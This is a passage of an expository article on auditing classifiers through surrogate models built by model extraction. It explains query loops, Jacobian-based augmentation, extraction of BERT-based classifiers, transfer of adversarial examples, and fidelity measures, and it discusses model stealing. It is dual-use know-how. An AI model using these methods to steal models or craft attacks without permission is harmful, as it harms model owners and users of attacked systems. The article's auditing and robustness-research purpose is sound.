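# Testing a model's robustness through a surrogate built from its answers

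## What it means to test a model through a surrogate

A machine-learning model is robust if it does not fail when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Robustness is easiest to test when the tester has the model itself, but many people with good reason to test a model do not have it, because companies sell access to their models over the internet and keep the models themselves secret. A tester can instead send inputs to the secret model, called the *target*, and train a second model, called the *surrogate*, on its answers. Training a surrogate this way is called *model extraction*. The tester then looks for weaknesses in the surrogate, which they can inspect fully, and treats any they find as evidence about the target.

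Take an auditor who has to test an image classifier, a model that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Say it recognises traffic signs. The owner allows her 5,000 images, which is her *query budget*, and the classifier returns one label for each. She cannot see its design, its training data or its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what it computes). She does have a large stock of photographs of signs and knows the right label for each. With invented numbers, her test runs like this:

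1. She sends 3,500 photographs to the target and records the labels.
2. She trains her own classifier on those 3,500 pairs. It learns to give the target's label, including where the target is wrong.
3. She sends 1,000 further photographs, which she kept out of the training, and compares the two models. They agree on 920, so the surrogate's *fidelity* on this set is 92%. The target labels 900 of the 1,000 correctly.
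4. She alters each of those 900 photographs slightly, trying to make the surrogate fail. This uses up no queries. She succeeds with 800.
5. She spends her last 500 queries on altered photographs. She picks 400 at random from the 800 that broke the surrogate, and 240 of them break the target too. She also sends all 100 on which her best attempt left the surrogate's label correct, and 10 of those break the target.
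6. She combines the counts. If 60% of the 800 break the target, that makes 480. With the other 10 she gets 490 out of 900, or about 54%.

That 54% estimates the *transfer rate*, which is the share of the target's originally correct answers that become wrong when the inputs are altered with changes computed on a surrogate. The 160 altered photographs that only the surrogate got wrong are *false alarms*, and the 10 that only the target got wrong are *misses*.

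In a similar early test on a real service, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had the online service MetaMind train a handwritten-digit classifier that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, then used a rule for generating new queries to double the set six times, to 6,400. The resulting surrogate recognised only 67% of standard test digits, a poor score for such an easy task, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the images they altered using the surrogate.

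### Gradients and the perturbation limit

Step 4 is the reason for building a surrogate. A *probe* is an input sent to a model to see whether it fails. The auditor could make probes without knowing anything about either model, for example by adding noise to photographs. A probe like this, drawn from a fixed distribution without regard to the model's weaknesses, is a *random probe*. A *crafted probe*, which the literature calls an adversarial example, is a much harsher test because the tester computes it to make one particular model fail. The usual way to compute it requires the model's gradient.

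A classifier turns pixel values into a score for each label. A formula called the loss measures how badly those scores fit the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list with one number per pixel, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Anyone who has the weights can compute the whole list in one go. A simple attack then brightens every pixel with a positive number and darkens every pixel with a negative one, all by the same small amount ε:

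x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and x′ the altered image. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and small changes to all of them add up when each one raises the loss. Random noise changes some values in the direction that raises the loss and others in the direction that lowers it, so most of its effect cancels.

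The number ε is the *perturbation limit*, the largest change the test allows. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, describes the general task as finding a change δ, no larger than ε by some agreed measure of size, such that the model's label for x + δ differs from the true label of x. The surveyed attacks assume that the true label stays the same after the change. This assumption is safe only while ε is small, since with no limit the auditor could paint a yield sign over a stop sign and count the model's new label as a failure. Papernot and colleagues allowed a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is a large change, though the digits stay legible, and the fooling rates above apply only to that limit.

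A tester has *white-box* access to a model if she has its weights and gradients, and *black-box* access if she can only send inputs and read outputs. Black-box interfaces may return anything from a single label to a score for every label. The auditor has black-box access to the target and white-box access to the surrogate, so she can run any white-box attack on the surrogate but cannot run one directly on the target.

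### What the surrogate buys, and the alternatives

With a surrogate, the tester can compute gradients, try a thousand variants of each photograph, and keep only the best. None of this loads the live system, where a flood of strange images might slow the service for its users.

The drawback, besides the 3,500 queries, is that everything she learns before step 5 is about the surrogate, not the target. More effort at step 2 does not change this. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that a model's answers do not even determine its weights. In a common type of network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing any answer. They also argue that training on answers is a poor way to get a model that agrees with the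 target on all possible inputs, which is what a tester of altered images would want.

An owner who has the weights can compute gradients on the target itself, so every failure found is a failure of the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, go further and describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. On that view, a surrogate is a workaround for limited access, and an auditor should ask for better access before building one. The paper lists ways to grant it without handing over the weights. The auditor can work on the owner's premises, or through an interface that runs her programs on the model and returns the results. The owner can also give her a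 mock model, in effect a surrogate, to develop tests that the owner then runs on the real model.

The other alternative is to attack the target directly through its interface. The auditor changes a photograph, queries the target, uses the answer to choose the next change, and repeats. Every success is against the target itself, so there are no false alarms, but the attack can take many queries. NIST says recent methods typically need under 1,000. Suya and colleagues report attacks that often need fewer than 100 when the interface returns a score for every label, but the auditor gets only labels. Her whole query budget would cover ten photographs at 500 queries each, or fifty at 100. Forcing one particular wrong label can take far more queries. Suya and colleagues set the limit at 100,000 when they compared methods for doing this with only the top score visible.

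Direct attack is better for finding a handful of confirmed failures. A surrogate becomes worthwhile for testing hundreds of images, because after the first 3,500 queries each further photograph needs only one more query. Testers can also combine the two by starting a direct search from a probe crafted on the surrogate.

In the most extreme case, the tester sends the target no queries while crafting the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attacks of this kind, which rely entirely on models the attacker already has. Using an *independent* surrogate, meaning one trained without the target's answers, avoids the queries needed to extract a copy of the target, but it gives the tester less reason to expect the two models to share weaknesses.

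### Who builds surrogates, and when a copy counts as stolen

White-box testing shows a model's owner what an attacker with full knowledge could do, but the owner may also use a surrogate to learn what an outsider could find. Because nobody can test every surrogate an attacker might build, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations test a model before release against attacks from more than two surrogates, with at least one internally similar to the model and at least one dissimilar. Only the owner can choose surrogates this way, since measuring the similarity requires access to the target's internals.

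Researchers disagree about how much access authorised auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is far too little for a rigorous audit. Both positions count against a surrogate result that nobody has checked on the target, because it lacks black-box evidence's one clear advantage, that it comes from the audited system itself, and its white-box findings are about a different model.

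Attackers use the copy to practise. RAND's *Model Extraction* calls stolen models safe "training ranges" for finding weaknesses before attacking the original. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, says attackers can use proxies to simulate full access to the target offline. Because this practice happens offline, failed attempts don't appear in the owner's logs.

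Researchers have shown this on a commercial product, Proofpoint's email filter. They collected the scores that the filter wrote into message headers, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to learn how to write emails that score well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) objected that the copied model commonly runs alongside a second scoring service. The objection is fair, and it applies to auditors too, because a surrogate of one component is poor evidence about the whole system. NIST lists the case as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

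An auditor and a thief may send the same queries and run the same training code. The copy is stolen if it is made without permission, and extraction without permission is usually called *model stealing*. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives, theft for economic gain and reconnaissance for later attacks, but someone who copies a model only to study its weaknesses has still taken a copy. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, treat unauthorised copying as a violation of intellectual property and note that current law protects models as trade secrets, but only until the secret becomes public.

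Permission to query a model does not clearly include permission to train a copy of it, so an auditor's contract should state who may hold the surrogate and what happens to it after the audit. The surrogate also needs guarding, because a leaked one is as useful to an attacker as one he built himself. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses and terms of engagement already cover this kind of privileged access. Papernot and colleagues were careful to attack only models created for their own account, and they disclosed the attacks to the companies involved.

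### Three claims a surrogate result may support

In her report, the auditor might claim that a given image makes the target fail, that the target fails at a certain rate, or that the target is robust. People confuse these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the next.

The auditor needs only one query to establish the first claim. It holds if she sends the altered stop sign, the target returns "yield", and a person still sees a stop sign. The surrogate's quality is irrelevant because she used it only to find the image. She has confirmed 250 images this way. She also has 400 altered photographs that broke the surrogate but that she never sent to the target. She can expect about 240 of them to break the target, but she cannot claim that any particular one does.

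To report a failure rate, she has to say which population of photographs it refers to and choose at random which probes to check. If she had sent the 400 on which the surrogate failed most badly, the 60% failure rate among them would tell her little about the rest. She also has to say which rate she means. Her 54% is the rate at which the target fails on her probes, one per photograph. The *worst-case failure rate* is the share of inputs for which at least one change within the limit makes the target fail. Among the photographs the target first gets right, it must be at least as high as the rate on her probes, and it may be much higher, because the target may withstand the change she tried and fail on another. If she had skipped step 5 and reported the surrogate's rate, 800 out of 900, she would have written 89% without knowing whether that was too high or too low. Neither figure measures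 how often the target fails in rain or poor light, for which she would need random probes that resemble those conditions.

Robustness is the hardest claim to establish because it requires that no harmful change exists. Suppose that in step 5 she had sent the target 500 of her 900 altered photographs, chosen at random, and it had labelled every one correctly. She could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of probes made her way break the target. This bound applies only to probes made that way. The target may have weak points where the surrogate has none, and she cannot search for them exhaustively, since even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. Casper and colleagues make the general point that black-box methods can show that failures exist, but no finite number of queries can guarantee their absence without further assumptions.

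A surrogate test relies on an assumption of this kind, that whatever would break the target would also show up as a weakness of the surrogate. The 10 misses in her original test are direct evidence against this assumption. Better tools do not help if she still applies them to the surrogate. Even if she proved from the surrogate's weights that no change within ε makes it mislabel a certain stop sign, she would not know whether such a change exists for the target.

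## Building the surrogate from the target's answers

The auditor in the example built her surrogate in a single pass, from 3,500 photographs and the target's labels for them. Researchers who have only a few suitable inputs usually start with those and use the half-trained surrogate to make more. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, a paper that also proposes a way for owners to detect such queries, set out the general loop:

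1. Collect a small set of inputs, called seeds.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Choose an architecture for the surrogate (the number, type and size of its layers) and the training settings, then train it on the recorded pairs.
4. Make new inputs, usually by altering inputs already in the set.
5. Send the new inputs to the target, add the new pairs to the set and train again.
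6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the query budget runs out.

Researchers now use the same loop on language models. One method in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) expands three seed queries into about 1,000, half from templates and half as follow-ups to the target's answers.

Most studies judge the finished surrogate by its accuracy or its fidelity to the target on ordinary inputs. A tester cares more about whether the surrogate fails on the same inputs as the target. Some choices made in building the surrogate improve its results on ordinary inputs but make its failures match the target's less closely, or the reverse.

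The training settings cost no queries, and they matter a great deal. Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates briefly, with fixed settings. Juuti and colleagues instead tried out many settings on the seeds, each time training on four fifths of them and checking on the remaining fifth. With 100 handwritten digits as seeds and no further queries, this raised agreement with the target from 40.0% to 82.9%. (Their agreement score is a form of fidelity that gives every class equal weight, however rare it is.)

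### Computing new queries from the surrogate

Papernot and colleagues had 100 digits and needed thousands of queries. Their rule for step 4, *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*, computes each new image from an old one. The Jacobian is like the gradient, but it has one row of rates for every label, and each row is about the surrogate's score for that label instead of the loss. For an image x, the tester takes the row for the label that the target gave to x, keeps only the signs of its entries, and moves every pixel by a fixed step λ:

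x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x))

Here J(x) is that one row. The tester keeps x, sends the new image to the target and records the label. Papernot and colleagues reason that the surrogate's output varies most in these directions, so it takes more examples there to bring the surrogate's decision boundaries, where the label changes, close to the target's.

Published accounts differ on which way the step goes. Read literally, the formula raises the surrogate's score for the label the image already has, which moves the image away from the boundary. Juuti and colleagues describe the same technique with the loss in place of the score, which flips every sign and moves the image towards the boundary, as in the simple attack described earlier. A refinement by Papernot and colleagues steps in both directions by switching the sign of λ every few rounds. They did this because repeated steps in one direction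 push pixel values past black or white, where the program has to cut them off. With a neural network as the target, the switching raised the share of matching labels after nine rounds from 78.01% to 89.28%.

Each round keeps every image in the set and adds one new image made from it, so the set doubles. After ρ rounds, n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs, so 100 seeds become 3,200 after five rounds. The tester queries only the new images each round, so the total number of queries equals the size of the set. Five rounds would fit within the 3,500 queries that the auditor used for training, but a sixth would bring the total to 6,400. Ten rounds would take 102,400.

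To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first few rounds, then made new images from only a fixed number of randomly chosen ones per round. Starting from 100 images, three rounds of doubling and seven rounds of 400 new images each give 100 · 2³ + 400 · 7 = 3,600 images. Combined with the switching of λ, this slower-growing version still matched the target better after nine rounds (82.90%) than the plain version did.

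The rule can also waste queries. Juuti and colleagues showed on a toy problem that if retraining barely changes the surrogate between rounds, successive steps move in the same direction and the new points overlap with old ones. They changed the rule to move each image in several small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label. This improved both agreement and transfer slightly on digits and by more than ten percentage points on traffic signs.

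### Real, unrelated and random inputs

If the aim is agreement, computed queries are a poor replacement for real data. In the same experiments, 500 real digits gave 93% agreement, while 100 real digits plus more than 100,000 computed ones gave 97.9% at best. For traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues reached 47% with 2,150 photographs, 50 of each of 43 signs. A surrogate trained on 430 photographs and about 110,000 images computed from them did about as well. They attribute the low agreement on signs to differences between the tester's photographs and those in the target's training set.

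In their review of 47 studies of image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues sort query data by how close it is to the target's own data: data from the same distribution, data on the same subject from a different distribution, data on other subjects, and no real data. The auditor's photographs of signs fall into the second category, which the review calls the least developed and possibly the most practical.

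Queries about subjects other than the target's can work surprisingly well for building a surrogate. Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, sent 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, to classifiers for different tasks and got back only labels. Their best surrogate agreed with a classifier for ten kinds of object on 94.28% of test images, but with a classifier for 67 kinds of indoor scene on only 60.52%. The photographs were not entirely unrelated to these tasks, because a collection as broad as ImageNet shares some subjects with almost any target. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that work on graphs, which are networks of linked items. Its surrogate, built with queries from three public datasets, performed about as well as a target pretrained on five larger ones.

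Random noise is the easiest source of inputs to obtain because it requires no data. Papernot and colleagues tried images of Gaussian noise, whose pixel values are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, but could not train a usable surrogate on them. They suspected that noise is too unlike real inputs. Other attempts failed for a more specific reason, which is that the target gave most noise images the same label. If a digit classifier labels almost every noise image "8", thousands of its answers contain hardly any information about how it distinguishes a 3 from a 5.

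Juuti and colleagues got a similar result with an older method that starts with random images and then searches between them for the target's boundaries. After 102,400 queries, the surrogate agreed with the target on random images better than any other surrogate they trained, but its agreement on real digits was only 6.3%.

### Random words and pretrained models

Random queries worked for text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text and released publicly. Anyone can *fine-tune* BERT into a classifier by adding a small final layer and training the model briefly on examples of a task. The researchers queried the target with strings of words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary, then fine-tuned their own copy of BERT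 on the answers. One target judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, with 93.1% accuracy. Although trained only on random strings, the surrogate reached 90.1% accuracy and agreed with the target on 92.8% of real sentences. The 67,349 queries would have cost about $62.

These queries were less random than pixel noise because they consisted of real words, and those for tasks with two-part inputs had some added structure. For example, when the target had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second string was a copy of the first with three words replaced. Even so, random words failed completely on a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage. Real text made better use of the query budget. With a tenth as many queries, drawn from Wikipedia sentences, the film-review surrogate reached 89.6%.

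Pretraining is the obvious explanation for the difference from Papernot's result. Papernot's surrogate began with random weights and had to learn everything about images from the target's answers. Krishna's surrogate already had a detailed representation of English, so it only had to learn how the target sorts it. Krishna and colleagues tested this explanation on a question-answering task with QANet, a smaller network without such pretraining. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions, but 55.9 when trained on answers to random-word questions. A BERT surrogate trained on random-word questions scored 79.1. The comparison changes the architecture along with the pretraining, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but QANet's score on real questions shows that it was not simply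 too small for the task.

A cleaner case comes from Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. They assume that the target's owner left the public model's weights unchanged and trained only the final layer. The tester can then run the public part herself. For each input it produces a list of numbers y, 768 of them in the version of BERT used here. The final layer has weights a_i and a constant b_i for each class i, and turns y into probabilities p_i that satisfy

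log p_i − log p_1 = (a_i − a_1) · y + (b_i − b_1)

The target's answer supplies the left side, and the tester computes y. This leaves a linear equation with 769 unknowns for each class after the first, so 769 sufficiently varied queries determine them all. A copy built from the answers to 769 sentences agreed with a film-review classifier on every validation example, but that classifier was weak, with 75% accuracy. When the owner had fine-tuned the whole network, which raised accuracy to 91%, the same method reached only 83% agreement even with 1,821 queries. A tester needs less from the target's answers when she already has more of the target.

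Later evidence from image models mostly fits this explanation. Raj and Varma built their surrogate from a foundation model, a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images for others to adapt. When the target's owner had trained only the final layer, the surrogate's agreement with the target was 94.28% if the target was built from the same pretrained model, but only 73.20% if it was built from ResNet-18, a smaller network pretrained on fewer images. When the owner had fine-tuned the whole network, agreement with the ResNet-18 target rose to 90.89%, about the same as for targets built from vision transformers. A shared starting point is therefore not always necessary for high agreement. Raj and Varma also used real photographs throughout, so their results do not show that pretraining would have made Papernot's experiment with noise succeed.

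Pretraining makes copying much easier, but the kind of noise matters too. Krishna and colleagues cite Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), who extracted a small digit classifier with high accuracy using Bernoulli noise, in which each pixel independently takes one of two values. Noise can evidently work without pretraining if the task is simple and the target assigns the noise varied labels.

Strong pretraining has a drawback for testers. In the 73.20% case, the surrogate labelled 82.97% of test images correctly and the target only 80.74%, partly because pretraining had given the surrogate knowledge that the target lacked. The higher accuracy helps someone who wants a cheap replacement for the target, but a surrogate that corrects the target's mistakes is less useful to an auditor trying to find them.

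A surrogate trained on random queries can match the target poorly on real text. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied the fully fine-tuned film-review classifier with 1,536 random strings, the copy agreed with it on 90% of other random strings but on only 63% of real sentences, where guessing would give about 50%. A copy built from the same number of real sentences agreed on 81% of real sentences and 89% of random strings. The target's answers to random queries are also partly accidental, so a surrogate trained on them fits many answers that a retrained target would not repeat. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and the five agreed closely on real questions (90.4 F1) but much less on random ones (41.2).

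### Labels or full probabilities

Suppose a target gives one photograph a 51% probability of "stop" and 49% of "yield", and gives another a 99% probability of "stop". Both get the label "stop", so an interface that returns only labels doesn't show that the first photograph is almost on the boundary between "stop" and "yield", while one that returns probabilities does.

Training the surrogate on the target's probabilities instead of only its labels makes little difference to accuracy and fidelity. In Krishna's film-review task, keeping only the labels lowered agreement from 94.9% to 94.2%. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities added between 0 and 3 percentage points to agreement. They found a larger effect on transfer, which they measured with a perturbation limit of 64/255, about a quarter of the scale from black to white. With 50 seeds per digit and no computed queries, the transfer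 rate was 48% for a surrogate trained on labels and 65% for one trained on probabilities. For traffic signs, almost any surrogate could make the target fail, so a more informative measure is how often an altered image produced a particular wrong label chosen in advance. That rate was 25% with labels and 35% with probabilities.

An auditor should ask for unaltered probabilities if the owner is willing to return them. If she looks only at fidelity, she could conclude that labels are good enough.

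### The surrogate's architecture

To find out how much the architecture matters, Juuti and colleagues trained digit classifiers of five designs, from a single layer with 7,851 parameters to five layers with 488,571. They tested every pairing of target and surrogate designs, five matched and 20 mismatched, and repeated each extraction ten times.

A surrogate simpler than the target often could not reproduce its labels, while a more complex one usually agreed with the target at least as well as a matched surrogate did. Transfer, however, fell in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, including all ten in which the surrogate was more complex. Against the three-layer target, a matched surrogate had a transfer rate of 78.4%, and a four-layer surrogate about half that. Two of the 19 drops were smaller than 1%, both between neighbouring designs, so a near match may sometimes be enough.

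In Papernot and colleagues' calibration experiment, the target misclassified 75.74% of the altered digits made with a surrogate that shared its architecture, and between 43.48% and 65.95% of those made with eight other surrogates. The gap narrowed when they allowed larger changes to the image. They concluded that the surrogate's architecture matters little, which is reasonable for an attacker who needs only some success and can change the image a lot, but a tester measuring a failure rate cannot ignore differences of this size.

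All the surrogates and targets in *PRADA* started from random weights. With pretrained models, a more powerful surrogate often agrees with the target more than one with the target's architecture does. Raj and Varma copied a ResNet-18 classifier for 256 kinds of object and got 25.27% agreement using another ResNet-18 as the surrogate, but 46.23% using a large vision transformer. They did not measure transfer, so we don't know whether attacks built on the transformer would also transfer better. Oliynyk and colleagues found that many past studies do not report whether the surrogate was pretrained, which limits their help on this question.

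### Why higher accuracy does not guarantee higher transfer

The sharpest conflict in *PRADA* comes from comparing two ways of making new queries for the traffic-sign target. One adds a random shift to each colour channel, the same for every pixel. The other, the modified Jacobian rule, moves each image towards a random wrong label. Both started from 430 photographs and made about 110,000 queries in all.

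| Training data | Agreement on test photographs | Altered images that produced the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Seeds and random colour shifts | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Seeds and steps towards a wrong label | 47.6% | 84.8% |

A tester who chose a surrogate by its agreement with the target would have picked the colour shifts and got a far weaker surrogate for crafting attacks. The two methods in the table used different step sizes, but the same conflict between agreement and attack strength also appeared in a run that used equal step sizes and only the target's labels.

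This is probably because the two scores depend on different parts of the target's behaviour. Ordinary photographs of signs vary a lot in brightness and contrast. Random colour shifts imitate that variation, so they teach the surrogate how the target labels ordinary photographs, most of which are far from any boundary. Crafted probes depend on which tiny changes to thousands of pixels bring a boundary closer, and the surrogate can only get this right if its training data includes the target's answers to such changes. This would also explain why probabilities improve transfer so much more than they improve agreement.

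Accuracy and transfer are related, however. Across the nine architectures in Papernot and colleagues' digit experiment, the correlation between them is about 0.88. The authors reported no strong correlation, but they based this on three traffic-sign surrogates, of which the least accurate transferred as well as the others or better. A surrogate that has barely learned the task usually transfers poorly too. But surrogates with similar accuracy can also transfer very differently. When Papernot and colleagues raised the step λ from 0.1 to 0.3, the surrogate's accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, while the share of altered digits that fooled the target at ε = 0.25 fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. Juuti and colleagues found instead that larger steps improved transfer under their modified rule. No step size is best in general, and a tester can only find out which one suits her target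 by trying some probes on it.

The transfer figure in the table is also high partly because of how Juuti and colleagues measured it. They made the training queries and the final probes from the same seed photographs, by similar methods and with the same maximum change, so the surrogate had already trained on the target's answers to images much like the probes. The rate could well be lower on new photographs, so the auditor made her probes from 1,000 photographs that she had kept out of the training.

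## What agreement with the target shows and leaves open

The auditor's surrogate gave the same label as the target on 920 (92%) of the 1,000 photographs she had kept out of its training. People usually judge a surrogate by this kind of figure. It gives an exact guarantee about failure rates, but only for photographs of the kind she compared, and she built the surrogate to study altered ones.

### Three ways to score a surrogate

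Write T(x) for the target's label for an input x, S(x) for the surrogate's label and y for the correct one. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With n test inputs x₁ to xₙ and m inputs u₁ to uₘ drawn at random from all possible inputs, the usual scores are:

- task accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[S(xᵢ) = yᵢ]
- fidelity on the test set = (1/n) Σ 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]
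- uniform agreement = (1/m) Σ 1[S(uⱼ) = T(uⱼ)]

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues reported the last two as error rates and drew 10,000 random inputs for the uniform one.

A toy case shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose an input is a single number from 0 to 100, but real inputs are spread evenly between 40 and 60. The correct label is "high" from 50 upwards and "low" below that. The target switches to "high" at 52, so it mislabels a tenth of real inputs. Surrogate A switches at 50. Surrogate B switches at 52, like the target, but also labels everything below 40 "high".

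| Model | Task accuracy | Fidelity on real inputs | Uniform agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | | |
| Surrogate A | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Surrogate B | 90% | 100% | 60% |

On real inputs B reproduces the target's mistake and A does not, so an auditor should prefer B.

Uniform agreement is of little use for testing image models, since uniformly random images look like static. Juuti and colleagues found that surrogates trained on 100 real digits, even those that did well on real digits, agreed with the target on about 10% of random images, the rate expected from guessing among ten labels. Their surrogate built from random images had the highest uniform agreement but did badly on real digits. It was also little use for attacks, since only 1.1% of the digits altered with its help made the target return the wrong label chosen in advance.

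A surrogate's task accuracy is not a reliable substitute for measuring its fidelity. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied 389 public image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.991 between the copies' accuracy and their agreement with their targets. But that correlation is across different targets on five datasets, some easier to copy than others, so it does not show that the more accurate of two surrogates for the same target is more faithful. The correlation also did not hold for badly trained targets. Many of these had copies with high agreement but widely varying accuracy, as expected when faithful copies reproduce their targets' errors.

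Fidelity is always relative to some set of inputs, which the tester has to choose. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a chosen distribution and note that someone who wants to construct adversarial examples would care about altered inputs.

### The guarantee

Take any fixed set of probes whose correct labels are known. Let f_S and f_T be the shares that the surrogate and the target mislabel, and let d be the share on which the two models give different labels. Then

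|f_S − f_T| ≤ d

To see why, let b be the share of probes on which both models fail, a the share on which only the surrogate fails (false alarms) and m the share on which only the target fails (misses). Then f_S = b + a and f_T = b + m, so the failure rates differ by |a − m|, which is at most a + m. The models give different labels on every false alarm and every miss, so a + m is at most d. The disagreement d can exceed a + m, because both models may fail on the same probe but give it different wrong labels.

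The target mislabels 10% of the auditor's 1,000 unaltered photographs, and the surrogate labels 8% of them differently from the target. The surrogate must therefore mislabel between 2% and 18% of the photographs.

The disagreement rate must be measured on the same probes as the failure rates. The surrogate failed on 89% of the 900 altered photographs. If the auditor had used the 8% disagreement rate from the unaltered photographs, she would have concluded that the target fails on at least 81% of the altered ones, but her checks put the figure at about 54%. The inequality does hold when both rates come from the altered photographs. She can expect 320 false alarms and 10 misses on them, so the models disagree on at least 37%, and their failure rates differ by less than that, 34 percentage points.

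To know d exactly, she must send every probe to the target, which also gives her the target's failure rate directly. The inequality is more useful when she estimates d from a sample. If she plans to run 10,000 noisy photographs through the surrogate, she can send 200 of them, chosen at random, to the target and estimate d for the whole set. She can then estimate how far the surrogate's failure rate could be from the target's on photographs of that kind.

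### From ordinary inputs to crafted ones

Fidelity is an average over inputs as they ordinarily occur, which almost never include photographs altered pixel by pixel to raise a model's loss. So if a surrogate had 95% fidelity on ordinary photographs, the other 5% would not be a margin of error for every use of the surrogate. Two models could agree on every ordinary photograph and disagree on every photograph altered this way, and their measured fidelity would still be 100%.

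A small disagreement between the surrogate and the target can matter a great deal once inputs can be perturbed. In the toy example with inputs between 40 and 60, both models might switch labels correctly at 50, except that the target returns the opposite label in ten slivers, each 0.01 wide and centred on the odd numbers from 41 to 59. The slivers contain 0.5% of real inputs, so fidelity is 99.5%. With a perturbation limit of 1, however, every real input can be moved into a sliver where the target mislabels it, so the target's worst-case failure rate is 100%. The surrogate's is 10%, because only inputs between 49 and 51 can cross its one boundary. An image has thousands of pixel values instead of one number, which leaves far more room for such slivers near every photograph.

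Jagielski and colleagues measured how agreement changes away from ordinary data. They used a target to label a set of small clothing images, then trained ten copies on the answers, each with different random choices. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered by the simple gradient attack (computed on the target with a limit of 25/255), and 60.2% on uniformly random images. The paper's text describes these figures as agreement among the ten copies, while a caption describes them as agreement with the target. Either way, agreement falls by 26 points between the ordinary and the altered images. This is one small dataset and one attack, so the size of the drop will differ elsewhere.

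*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4% as the highest fidelity that a copy reached even with the target's training data and settings. In another experiment in the same 2019 paper, copies of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% with 4,000 queries, so 93.4% is not a general ceiling.

### Why the answers do not determine one surrogate

The auditor's 3,500 labels constrain the surrogate at 3,500 points. Many different functions fit those points about equally well, and the one she gets depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and even the hardware. When Jagielski and colleagues gave the copies the target's own starting weights and order, leaving only tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic, agreement on the altered images rose only to 73.6%.

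With simple models the problem can disappear. Linear equations like those Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used to recover a network's final layer can recover an entire two-class logistic regression. The model has one weight for each of the input's d features plus a constant, so d + 1 suitable queries determine all its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues copied such models with 41 queries on average and found no disagreement on test data or on random inputs. A small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took more queries. After 1,112, the copy matched it on 98.17% of test inputs but only 94.32% of random ones, and both figures passed 99.9% after 11,125. Those targets returned probabilities, whereas the auditor has 3,500 labels without probabilities for a network that may have millions of parameters.

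In the worst case, no realistic number of queries is enough to establish that a surrogate matches its target everywhere. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that return zero except in a tiny part of the input space. If each input value can take p levels, a network of width 3k can confine its non-zero answers to a share p⁻ᵏ of all inputs, and finding them can take on the order of pᵏ queries. With the 256 levels of an ordinary image and k = 4, a network 12 neurons wide would need about 4.3 billion queries. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but the construction rules out a guarantee that covers every network. They also prove that deciding whether two networks agree everywhere is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

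They did recover the weights of networks with a single hidden layer without training a copy, but they needed the target's raw scores to 64-bit precision, which the auditor doesn't get.

### How different can equally good surrogates be?

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) tried to measure the spread among surrogates that match the target about equally well. They trained one target per dataset and copied it once with each of two extraction methods. They then made variants of each surrogate with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons, rather than repeating the extraction. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10% and drew 5,000 variants at each rate, or 500 for the text task.

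They compare the variants h with a reference model h₀, here the extracted surrogate, using two main measures:

- ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]
- discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

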